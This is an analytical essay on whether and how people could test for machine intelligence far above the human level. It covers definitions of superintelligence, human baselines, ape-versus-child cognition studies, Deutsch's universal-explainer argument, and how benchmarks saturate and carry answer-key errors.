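# Recognising and Testing for Machine Intelligence Far Above the Human Level

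## What it means for a machine to be far more intelligent than people

"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical machine that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. Examiners normally test candidates by comparing their answers with answers already known to be correct. This works when the examiner knows at least as much about the questions as the candidate does. A machine far above the human level can give correct answers that no examiner could have found, and examiners may be unable to distinguish them from mistakes.

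Teachers meet a small version of the problem when a gifted pupil solves an exercise by an unfamiliar method. The teacher can usually check the method line by line. A machine's method may be too advanced for people to follow, or its answer may have no steps to check, as with advice about a peace treaty. How much people can learn from a test in such cases depends on what they want it to show, which is hard to specify for intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wrote that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", and that the difficulty is especially acute for artificial systems very different from humans.

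### The main definitions and what each asks of a test

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, "any man" requires the machine to beat the leading number theorist at number theory and the leading diplomat at negotiation, although no single person is both, and "all" means that one weak subject disqualifies it. Good counted the design of machines among the intellectual activities and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This suggests at least one concrete test, in which the machine and the best engineers work from the same design brief and both designs are built and compared.

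In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. The word "practically" allows for a few weak spots, which Good's "all" does not. Including wisdom makes testing harder because there is no answer key for it, whereas people can examine the results of scientific creativity. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, so a test only needs to measure performance. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

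Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which offers a preliminary definition. Wilks (2019), in a critical lecture for Gresham College, noted that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague. The book then distinguishes three more specific forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. It is the easiest form to test because people could eventually reach all of its answers themselves. Examiners can prepare an answer key at their own pace and then time the system.

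A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, requires its overall performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system, rather than only that of the best person. A collective does well on work that divides into parts, so the choice of tasks can bias the result. In the reading-group guide's example, someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit faster than one.

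The third form is quality superintelligence. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe it as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. According to the reading-group guide, it need not be better or faster at the tasks people can do, so a test built entirely from those tasks might give it an ordinary score. The evidence for its superiority would lie in tasks that people cannot do, for which examiners have no answer key. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually produce the other two, so that in the long run all three could do the same things, but a test measures what a system can do now.

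### The Google DeepMind bar

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher standard for superintelligence than Good or Bostrom did. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in a single domain. The report compares ASI with groups partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, a distinction that is unclear for software because one system may run as millions of copies at once.

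They illustrate the definition by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated learning of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such groups, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000, for example, would do 200,000 person-years of work, compared with one year for the machine.

People become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so any threshold that refers to people keeps moving unless it specifies a date. In the extreme case, a human team could match an ASI on every task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Limiting the team to 2010 tools and ten years rules this out.

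Nobody can run this comparison as it stands, because no funder will employ 20,000 experts for a decade, with sixteen-year-old software, as the control group for one question. The nearest substitute is the record of a whole field that has worked on a problem for decades and failed, which gives a rough idea of what the imaginary group would have managed. But a machine that then solves the problem has passed on only one task, and to meet the definition it must pass on virtually all of them.

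It is also unclear how demanding this standard is, because nobody knows how much the last ten thousand experts add. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated from four lists of major advances that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. If the first commenter is right, 20,000 experts may do little better than 200, and the standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Under the second explanation, a large group would still add about as much as expected. The comments include no data that could show which explanation is correct.

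Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. Examiners could test this by giving the same tasks to the machine alone and to the machine with a team, then comparing how they do. They would still need a way to score the results and a wide range of tasks, because a team would also add nothing to a pocket calculator doing long division. Genewein and colleagues dropped the idea for other reasons. The definition sets a higher bar, potentially quite a bit higher, because people who use AI to amplify their own abilities might keep contributing far into the superhuman range. Genewein and colleagues also worried that the name could lead readers to overlook that people would still be needed to use the machine for things people find worthwhile, even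 if they could add no thinking of their own.

### Compared with whom

A human baseline is the test score of a specified group of people, used for comparison with a machine's score. If 200 nurses average 71% on a set of diagnostic questions, the baseline for nurses is 71%. Proposals differ widely on who should be in the group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates a scale by Morris and colleagues that is based on percentiles of skilled adults. On that scale, a system is "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman"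 if it outperforms everyone.

Whether a machine counts as superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with and what tools they have. Suppose a machine finds 80 of 100 faults in a large computer program. The median adult finds none and the best specialist finds 60, but the specialist with a good scanning tool finds 85 and a company's whole security department finds 90. The machine is superhuman by the first two comparisons and below human level by the last two.

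Such disagreements also occur in the literature. Morris and colleagues place AlphaGo at the virtuoso level of their scale, alongside the chess computer Deep Blue, while Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman. The DeepMind report also mentions a system that reaches expert level in a broad range of fields and exceeds it in none. No person is an expert in everything, so such a system would outclass any individual but only equal a well-staffed organisation. Genewein and colleagues place it between AGI and ASI without classifying it further, because they consider intelligence a continuum and think the exact thresholds matter less than a clear distance between them.

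Most proposals do a poor job of specifying how far above people a machine must be. A percentile scale puts a machine that narrowly beats the best human at the same top level as one that beats the best human a thousandfold. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) requires a superintelligent system to beat ensembles of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. But significance shows only that a lead is real, so a tiny lead will pass given enough trials. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) requires a much larger lead. Its "bare baseline" for superintelligence is a large number of well-coordinated systems, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. However, the essay also describes superintelligence as unpredictable by definition, which gives test designers little help.

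Some researchers would give up the comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised capabilities, which the most capable machines need not mirror, and proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns about using tests made for one kind of mind on another. A dog would score nothing on a good human intelligence test, at least in part because it cannot read. These are fair objections to particular tests, but calling a machine "far more intelligent than people" still requires comparing it with people.

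### Three kinds of question

Whichever group serves as the baseline, an examiner has to mark the answers. The ground truth of a question is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. For example, there is a definite number of fish in Lake Geneva at noon today, though nobody has counted them. Testing depends on how the examiner can find the ground truth.

In school examinations and many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI systems, the examiners already know the answers. Such a test can show that a machine is faster than people if it is timed, and that the machine knows more than any one specialist if many specialists wrote the answer key together. But it cannot show that the machine knows something its examiners do not, because the machine can at best match the key on each question.

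Other problems are checkable, meaning that people can verify an answer even though they may be unable to find it. For example, finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes about two dozen trial divisions by hand, but confirming that 89 times 97 is right takes one multiplication. With much longer numbers, the search becomes hopeless for a person while the multiplication remains routine. On problems like these, examiners can still mark a machine's work when it surpasses their own ability.

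That leaves questions that people can neither answer nor check, such as which of two draft constitutions would serve a new country better over the next 200 years. A machine might give the right answer with excellent reasons, but people could judge only whether the reasons convinced them. A test that relies on their judgment measures persuasiveness along with intelligence and cannot separate the two. Much of what Bostrom meant by general wisdom probably involves such questions, so his definition requires superiority in an area where people would have great trouble confirming it.

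Questions can move from one kind to another. Anybody can mark a machine's forecast, for example, but only after the event. Sometimes the only obstacle to checking an answer is the expense or the risk. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service to tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. The model put the chance of success at 20% to 40%, but Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the business would make money,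 because he feared taking customers' money and giving them poor value.

### Uneven ability

All the definitions of superintelligence require breadth, but present systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Many writers call this uneven ability "jagged". In an example from Mollick's article, Fable 5.2 rebuilt, as a website, a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thought the work would have taken people months, and found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model identified neither problem until Mollick complained.

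Ability can also be uneven within a single task. Burden asks what people should make of a chess computer that defeats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Its average result might look excellent but would mislead anyone who relied on it. A test for superintelligence therefore has to sample widely enough to find the worst results and report them along with the average. Genewein and colleagues expect the problem to persist, since the abilities of any actual system may stay uneven even if intelligence, measured as an average over all computable tasks, rises smoothly with computing power.

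By late November 2026, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer within a day. That same month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

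## What the comparison with chimpanzees shows, and what it does not

People who expect machines far above the human level often predict that such a machine would be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. This comparison leads to a pessimistic argument about testing. Chimpanzees cannot follow a proof in algebra or the drafting of a treaty, so they cannot tell good work from bad and could not mark an examination for humans. By the same reasoning, humans could not mark an examination for a superintelligence.

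The argument assumes that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people could also exist above people, which is disputed. It also treats three abilities as one: copying what a more intelligent being does, understanding why it works, and recognising that the being is more intelligent. An examiner may be able to test for superior intelligence without the first two.

### Copying, understanding and detecting

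At Bossou in Guinea, wild chimpanzees crack nuts on a stone anvil by hitting them with another stone. About a quarter never learn to do it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reports that these chimpanzees want the nuts and watch others crack them day after day. Some put the nut on the anvil and hit it with a fist, while others leave it on the ground and hit it with a stone. Read and colleagues think that these animals can keep only two objects in mind at once, and the technique needs three. In Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire, where chimpanzees use exposed tree roots as anvils, all of them learn. A root stays where it is, so on this account the animal has to keep track of only the nut and the hammer.

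Another researcher disputes this explanation and instead blames a poor grasp of physical forces. Either way, the Bossou chimpanzees cannot copy the method but keep trying, which suggests they have noticed that it works for their neighbours.

People can also detect a success they do not understand. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. The person does not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, so they could not recognise the design as a way to cool a house. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how strange a superior strategy might look in advance. But once somebody had built the machine and turned it on, the person would feel the cold air.

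An animal can likewise register that it keeps losing without knowing why. A commenter on the post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that a stag will often yield to a rival without a fight. This is weak evidence, since the stag is presumably judging strength and the behaviour may be largely inherited. The human case is clearer. Somebody who loses at cards every Friday for a year has good reason to think that the opponent plays better, or cheats, even if the opponent's play makes no sense to them.

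So even if people could not copy or understand a superintelligence, it does not follow that they could not detect one. However, they could detect it only through results they are able to observe. A chimpanzee might notice that its keeper can always open the door, but not that the keeper has also proved a theorem. It also could not tell an ordinary keeper from Einstein, because both open the door every time. Similarly, people might establish that a machine beats them at everything they can observe and still have no idea by how much.

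### Apes and children on the same tasks

Experiments that give humans and chimpanzees the same tasks do not find the single large gap in intelligence that the analogy assumes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Every participant took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, and six were social, such as working out what an experimenter was trying to do.

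The table gives the share of correct responses in each half of the battery and on some of the tasks.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Tracking a reward after its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
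| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks, but only on average. An examiner who used only the stick task would conclude that chimpanzees are three times as capable as children, while one who used only the demonstration task would conclude that children are more than eight times as capable as chimpanzees. Guessing may also partly explain the tie, because lucky guesses narrow the gap between strong and weak candidates, and candidates could succeed by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

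Herrmann and colleagues took the results as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, since that should have put the children ahead on both halves. They argued that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which let children learn everything else from their culture. They allowed that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes, which include people's intentions. The children did better on the physical tasks that required a judgment about causes before they touched anything, which fits this explanation.

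The age of the participants also affects the result. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with a group that included many adults. Read and colleagues describe a later study by Wobber and colleagues (2014) that compared children with young chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged two to four. At two, the children and the apes did about equally well on the physical tasks. After that the children improved each year and the apes did not. A researcher who tested only two-year-olds would have missed the later difference.

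Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans had designed and administered the battery, and that a different one could have given different results. They checked whether the apes were ill at ease, but the apes approached new people and objects more readily than the children did. It is harder to assess what the battery leaves out. Other researchers have since given versions of it to more species, and *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) report results close to those of the great apes. If ravens perform like chimpanzees, and chimpanzees perform like toddlers on the physical half, then the battery must omit most of what separates an adult engineer from all of them. This is unsurprising, because the designers had to choose tasks that an ape could attempt. A test for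 superintelligence built from tasks that people can attempt may have the same gap, and so rank the machine beside a bright graduate.

### Ayumu and the numerals

In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had outperformed people on a memory task. Five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order. Ayumu succeeded about 79% of the time, and none of the nine humans came close. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better memory of this kind than adult humans.

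But Ayumu had practised for many sessions before being compared with humans who had no practice. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), Silberberg and Kearns let two people practise, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who reached 90% against Ayumu's 80%, according to Read and colleagues. The original claim has nevertheless spread widely. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (2024), Collins corrected his own 2012 blog post, which had repeated it.

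The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, an extract from a 2016 book, was less impressed by the replies. He wrote that people had matched Ayumu only on five numerals, whereas Ayumu could recall nine with 80% accuracy and had also beaten a British memory champion. He thought wounded pride motivated the American scientists who trained to beat a chimpanzee. He may be right about their motives, but the original comparison gave practice only to the chimpanzees.

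Ayumu may also be unusual for a chimpanzee. Discover magazine reported that his mother, Ai, did worse than the human students, and Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reported that the two species had similar scores overall. One animal's best performance is weak evidence of the average for its species.

It is not even clear what the task measures. Read and colleagues suspect that an image of the numerals may linger in the eye after the squares appear, which would let the player read off the answers without using working memory, the small store of things a mind can keep active at once. They also reanalysed an earlier version, in which the numerals stayed visible until the player touched the lowest one. With five numerals, Ai got 13 of 20 trials right (65%), and the experimenters credited her with a memory for five items. But the player can see the first numeral when touching it,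 and the last is under the only square left, so only three positions have to be remembered. An animal that remembered two of them and guessed between the last two squares would be right half the time, and by luck would get 13 or more right in about one of every eight runs of 20 trials. Ai's score is therefore consistent with a memory for either two items or five. Read and colleagues estimate about two for chimpanzees, compared with the traditional estimate of seven for human adults.

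De Waal gives other examples of results that depended on the examiner. His capuchin monkeys did badly at recognising faces only on one day of the week, when a student volunteer kept fidgeting and adjusting her hair. This apparently made the monkeys nervous, and they improved dramatically once she left the project. Male experimenters stress mice enough to change their responses, and so does a T-shirt that a man has worn.

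De Waal argues that scientists once assumed apes imitate, then redefined imitation as something more demanding that only humans could do. An examiner who is sure of the ranking beforehand can, without noticing, choose a definition that preserves it. Tests of a superintelligence could be biased in either direction. Examiners who expect people to stay ahead may dismiss each success as not really intelligence, while those who expect the machine to be brilliant may give it credit for answers that are merely strange.

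### Which abilities the comparison is about

If the choice of task can reverse the ranking of apes and toddlers, anyone who uses the animal comparison should specify the tasks. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that few people do. He cites a 2015 radio interview in which Nick Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, and that machines with more of it could be very powerful relative to people. Bostrom's example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock objects that this conveys helplessness without establishing which capacities would put people in the gorilla's position. He thinks anyone who uses the comparison should specify what the machine could do and why this would let it overpower people who resisted.

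Brock also notes that different definitions of intelligence imply different tests. François Chollet, the AI researcher to whom Yudkowsky was replying, defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In one paper Bostrom uses it to mean roughly the capacity to find means to an end. A machine could score highly on one and poorly on the other, whether or not a single quantity underlies both. The objection shows that the phrase "as far above us as we are above gorillas" is almost no help in deciding what to test, though it does not show that a machine could never dominate people.

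*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that the comparison is also weak because it rests on a single case. Leopards are presumably less intelligent than the chimpanzees they share forests with, but they quite often kill them. The author, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest species in an area controls the rest. If humans are the only example, something other than greater intelligence may explain their dominance. Several people who replied to the post suggested the accumulation of knowledge over many generations. One of them pointed out that humans of 100,000 years ago, who had much the same brains as people today, might have seemed only somewhat remarkable compared with chimpanzees.

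### Whether the gap could open again

Yudkowsky makes perhaps the strongest case that a second gap, between humans and machines, is possible in his reply to Chollet. Chollet had argued that an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever more capable machines, cannot happen, partly because any mind depends on its body, its environment and its civilisation. Yudkowsky answers that the same is true of chimpanzees, yet humans still became much smarter than them. He thinks anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence must explain why the argument would not also rule out humans.

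Chollet had also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have brains of the same basic design, so the differences between them reveal little about what other designs could do. Similarly, the inability of even the smartest chimpanzee to build a rocket does not show that humans cannot reach the Moon.

He also argues that generality comes in degrees, and illustrates this with methods for predicting coin flips. The crudest method always gives heads a 73% chance, which works perfectly for a coin with exactly that bias and badly for most others. A better one is Laplace's rule of succession, which learns from the flips it has seen. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

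(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, this comes to about two thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, but it ignores the order of the flips. If the sequence "heads, tails, tails" repeats four times, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/14, or about 36%, on the next flip. A person spots the pattern and is almost certain of heads.

Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above the person on this scale. It is an idealised method that can learn any sequence that a short computer program could generate. No real computer could carry out the calculation, but the method shows that there is room above people. For example, a short program can produce the binary digits of pi from the thousandth place onwards, but to a person they look like the flips of a fair coin. A person who has been told the rule can still check it against the next hundred digits.

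These arguments remove objections to a second gap but do not show that one will appear. Yudkowsky limits his reply to whether Chollet's arguments are valid and does not try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees came mostly from two steps that can happen only once. One was from having no symbolic language to having one that can express complex ideas. The other was from no cumulative technology to tools that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have no theory of physics at all, whereas humans can already predict the motion of the planets with great accuracy. A machine could make the predictions better, but it could not repeat the move from nothing to something. Vinding adds that much of the leap happened between early humans and modern ones, through culture, so it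 is a mistake to credit it all to bigger brains. (Vinding also repeats the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, which the later studies contradict, but the argument does not depend on it.)

The ape experiments give this view some support. The children's largest advantage was in learning from a demonstration, which is the skill that cumulative culture most needs. In a written discussion with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo said he had once found the human leap a fairly compelling reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. He changed his mind after concluding that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap, and that no such shift would occur in AI training.

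Vinding is therefore hopeful about how well people could understand a superior mind. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says that mathematics could describe the limits of even a computer built around a star.

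This kind of knowledge would help an examiner catch some mistakes. People who know that energy is conserved can reject a machine's design for a perpetual motion engine, however clever its explanation sounds, and chimpanzees have no comparable way of catching a human's mistakes. But knowing the limits on all engines does not enable people to judge which of two unfamiliar designs will run better. Hanson and Naam show that people could understand some general facts about a superintelligence, but not that they could evaluate its work.

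Yudkowsky's air conditioner example is also a problem for Vinding's argument. The person in 1517 already had language, writing and cumulative technology, so both of Vinding's steps were complete. Yet 500 years of further progress produced a design that this person could not have evaluated in advance. A gap can therefore be large enough to defeat an examiner without another step from nothing to something. Unlike the chimpanzee, the person from 1517 could learn the physics involved, and a patient teacher could probably explain pressure and temperature within a few weeks. Whether people could catch up with a superintelligence in the same way depends on whether they can be taught everything it knows.

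### Whether any thought is beyond people in principle

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans are universal explainers, who can come to understand anything that can be explained. He gave a two-part argument for this in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The part about hardware is that a brain, like an ordinary computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Its hardware is therefore limited only in speed and memory, and people could extend both with whatever technology a more intelligent mind uses.

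The part about software concerns concepts that a human mind might be unable to hold. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch answers that any special piece of brain needed for such a concept would be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do the same job, and a person with the device attached would have the concept.

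Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection shaped human brains for reproducing, which does not guarantee that they can understand black holes. This is a reason to doubt that humans are universal explainers, but it does not refute Deutsch, because selection can produce abilities that go well beyond their original use, as the human ability to do algebra shows.

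Patel raised a more practical objection. More than a fifth of American adults, he said, scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they too could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, except in cases of brain damage, such people have different ideas and interests rather than inferior hardware, and could learn if they wanted to enough. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. This reply is hard to test, because Deutsch can always say that people who failed to learn something did not want to enough.

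Another objection is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to learn the symbol manipulations of logic. In principle the child could have performed any computation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. Similarly, Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewrote the brain neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes have nearly all the hardware they need and still understand nothing of quantum theory, so being able to run any program in principle is evidently not enough for understanding in practice.

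It is also unclear what evidence could settle the question. A commenter under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that if there were something humans could not think of, they would not notice it was missing. The long record of problems that humans have eventually understood is consistent with Deutsch's view, but a mind with permanent blind spots would have a similar record, because it would never have noticed the problems in its blind spots.

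Deutsch accepts limits of time. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Much shorter times would still be a problem for examiners. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 44 million words a year, so an explanation of 44 trillion words would take a million years to read, even if every sentence were clear. Nobody could use it to mark an answer, even though it would be within human reach in the sense Deutsch intends. His remedy is to make the reader faster, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a human brain, and Patel doubted that it would be easy.

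Memory adds a further difficulty. People can write things down, which lets them store more but does little to increase how much they can consider at once. A million people could divide the 44 trillion words and finish reading them in a year, but each would know only a millionth of the explanation. This would be enough if every step could be checked separately, as in a formal proof, which a computer can check even when it is far too long for anyone to read. But the parts of a plan to reorganise a country's economy affect one another, so a sensible tax in one chapter may ruin a sensible pension in another. Nobody knows how many important truths have no short explanation, or therefore how often examiners would reach this limit.

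## Why tests made from human answers stop measuring at the top

Most tests run out of questions that a machine can get wrong long before its explanations become too long for anyone to read. If two systems both score 50 out of 50, the test cannot rank them, even if one barely managed full marks and the other could easily have answered much harder questions. A test's ceiling is the level above which it can no longer distinguish better performers, and researchers call a test saturated once the best candidates have reached its ceiling.

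### How a test loses its precision

Psychologists describe this effect with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place candidates and questions on the same scale. In a common version, the probability that a candidate answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its sharpness, meaning how abruptly the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. By convention the average person has an ability of 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, so about one person in 740 has an ability above 3.

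The table describes an exam of 50 questions, all with difficulty 3 and sharpness 1.5. The standard error is the typical error in estimating ability from the score. It equals 1 divided by the square root of 50a²P(1 − P).

| Ability (θ) | Expected score out of 50 | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 47.6 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 49.5 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 49.97 | 4.0 |

The exam is most precise for candidates who get about half the questions right, because an examiner learns little from a question that a candidate is almost certain to answer correctly. Between ability 5 and ability 8, the expected score rises by little more than two marks while the measurement error grows ninefold. An error of 4 units is as large as the gap between an average person and the best of about 30,000. Lengthening the exam reduces the error only slowly, and examiners would need about 4,100 of these questions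 to measure an ability of 8 as precisely as 50 measure an ability of 5.

A perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability. The usual method is to choose the ability that makes the observed score most likely. A candidate of ability 4.8 would get all 50 questions right about 4% of the time, one of ability 6 about 58% of the time, and one of ability 8 about 97% of the time. The probability keeps rising towards 100% as ability increases, so no finite ability fits best. Examiners can reasonably conclude that the candidate is above 4.8, but they have no upper limit. They could get a finite estimate by assuming in advance how abilities are distributed. That is reasonable for schoolchildren, but for a new kind of machine the assumption would largely determine the estimate.

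Asking harder questions raises a test's ceiling but doesn't remove it. Fifty questions of difficulty 8 would measure a candidate of ability 8 very well, but somebody has to write them and know the answers. If human ability follows a bell curve, the ablest of eight billion people is at about 6.3 and would get only about 7% of those questions right. Writers can set questions somewhat harder than they could answer as candidates, because they can spend months on a problem that a candidate must solve in an afternoon.

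### Why there can be no IQ of 1,000

An IQ score is a rank within a population, although it looks like a quantity that could rise for ever. Test makers give the questions to a large sample of people, rank them, and assign scores so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of people, but is not necessarily 30% more intelligent than average, because the scores do not count units of intelligence.

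A score reached by one person in eight billion is about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, a score reached by one person in about 10^784. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A machine that outperformed everyone would rank first however large its lead, as it would on the percentile scale of Morris and colleagues.

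Scores on real IQ tests stop being meaningful well below 195. A sample of 2,000 people should include only about three who score above 145, so test makers have almost nobody to compare a higher scorer with.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further, and they can reverse the ranking at the top. Suppose 5 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. A system that is always right scores 95. A weaker system gets 93 of the other 95 questions right, but it learned from the same misleading textbooks as the examiners and repeats four of their five errors, so it scores 97. An examiner who looks only at the scores will prefer the weaker system and think the perfect one can still improve.

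Such errors are common enough to matter. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined popular tests of language understanding and found wrong or ambiguous answers in the answer keys. One question asked whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage supplied with it described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer was yes. A person who reads the passage carefully loses a mark and could score below a machine that has learned, from similar questions, accidental patterns connecting their wording to the official answers.

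Harder questions are more likely to have wrong official answers, since fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 expert-written questions, published in 2025 as a replacement for easier tests. That year the research group FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with published evidence. If all of those answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 71% on that part. Examiners can find some errors by looking at where experts disagree, but this misses mistakes that all the experts share.

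### How quickly hard tests have run out

In 2023, Declerck and colleagues found that people ranked 23rd on the leaderboard for GLUE, a well-known language test, and eighth on the one for its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The researchers left out tests of mathematical reasoning because machines were still so far behind people. On one such test, people scored 87% and the best system scored 54.2%.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models scored about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that runs from chemistry to law, by late 2024. Experts in the relevant field average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and the same paper puts the best models at 85% to 88%. Leading models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when it launched in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro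 reached 37.5% ten months later.

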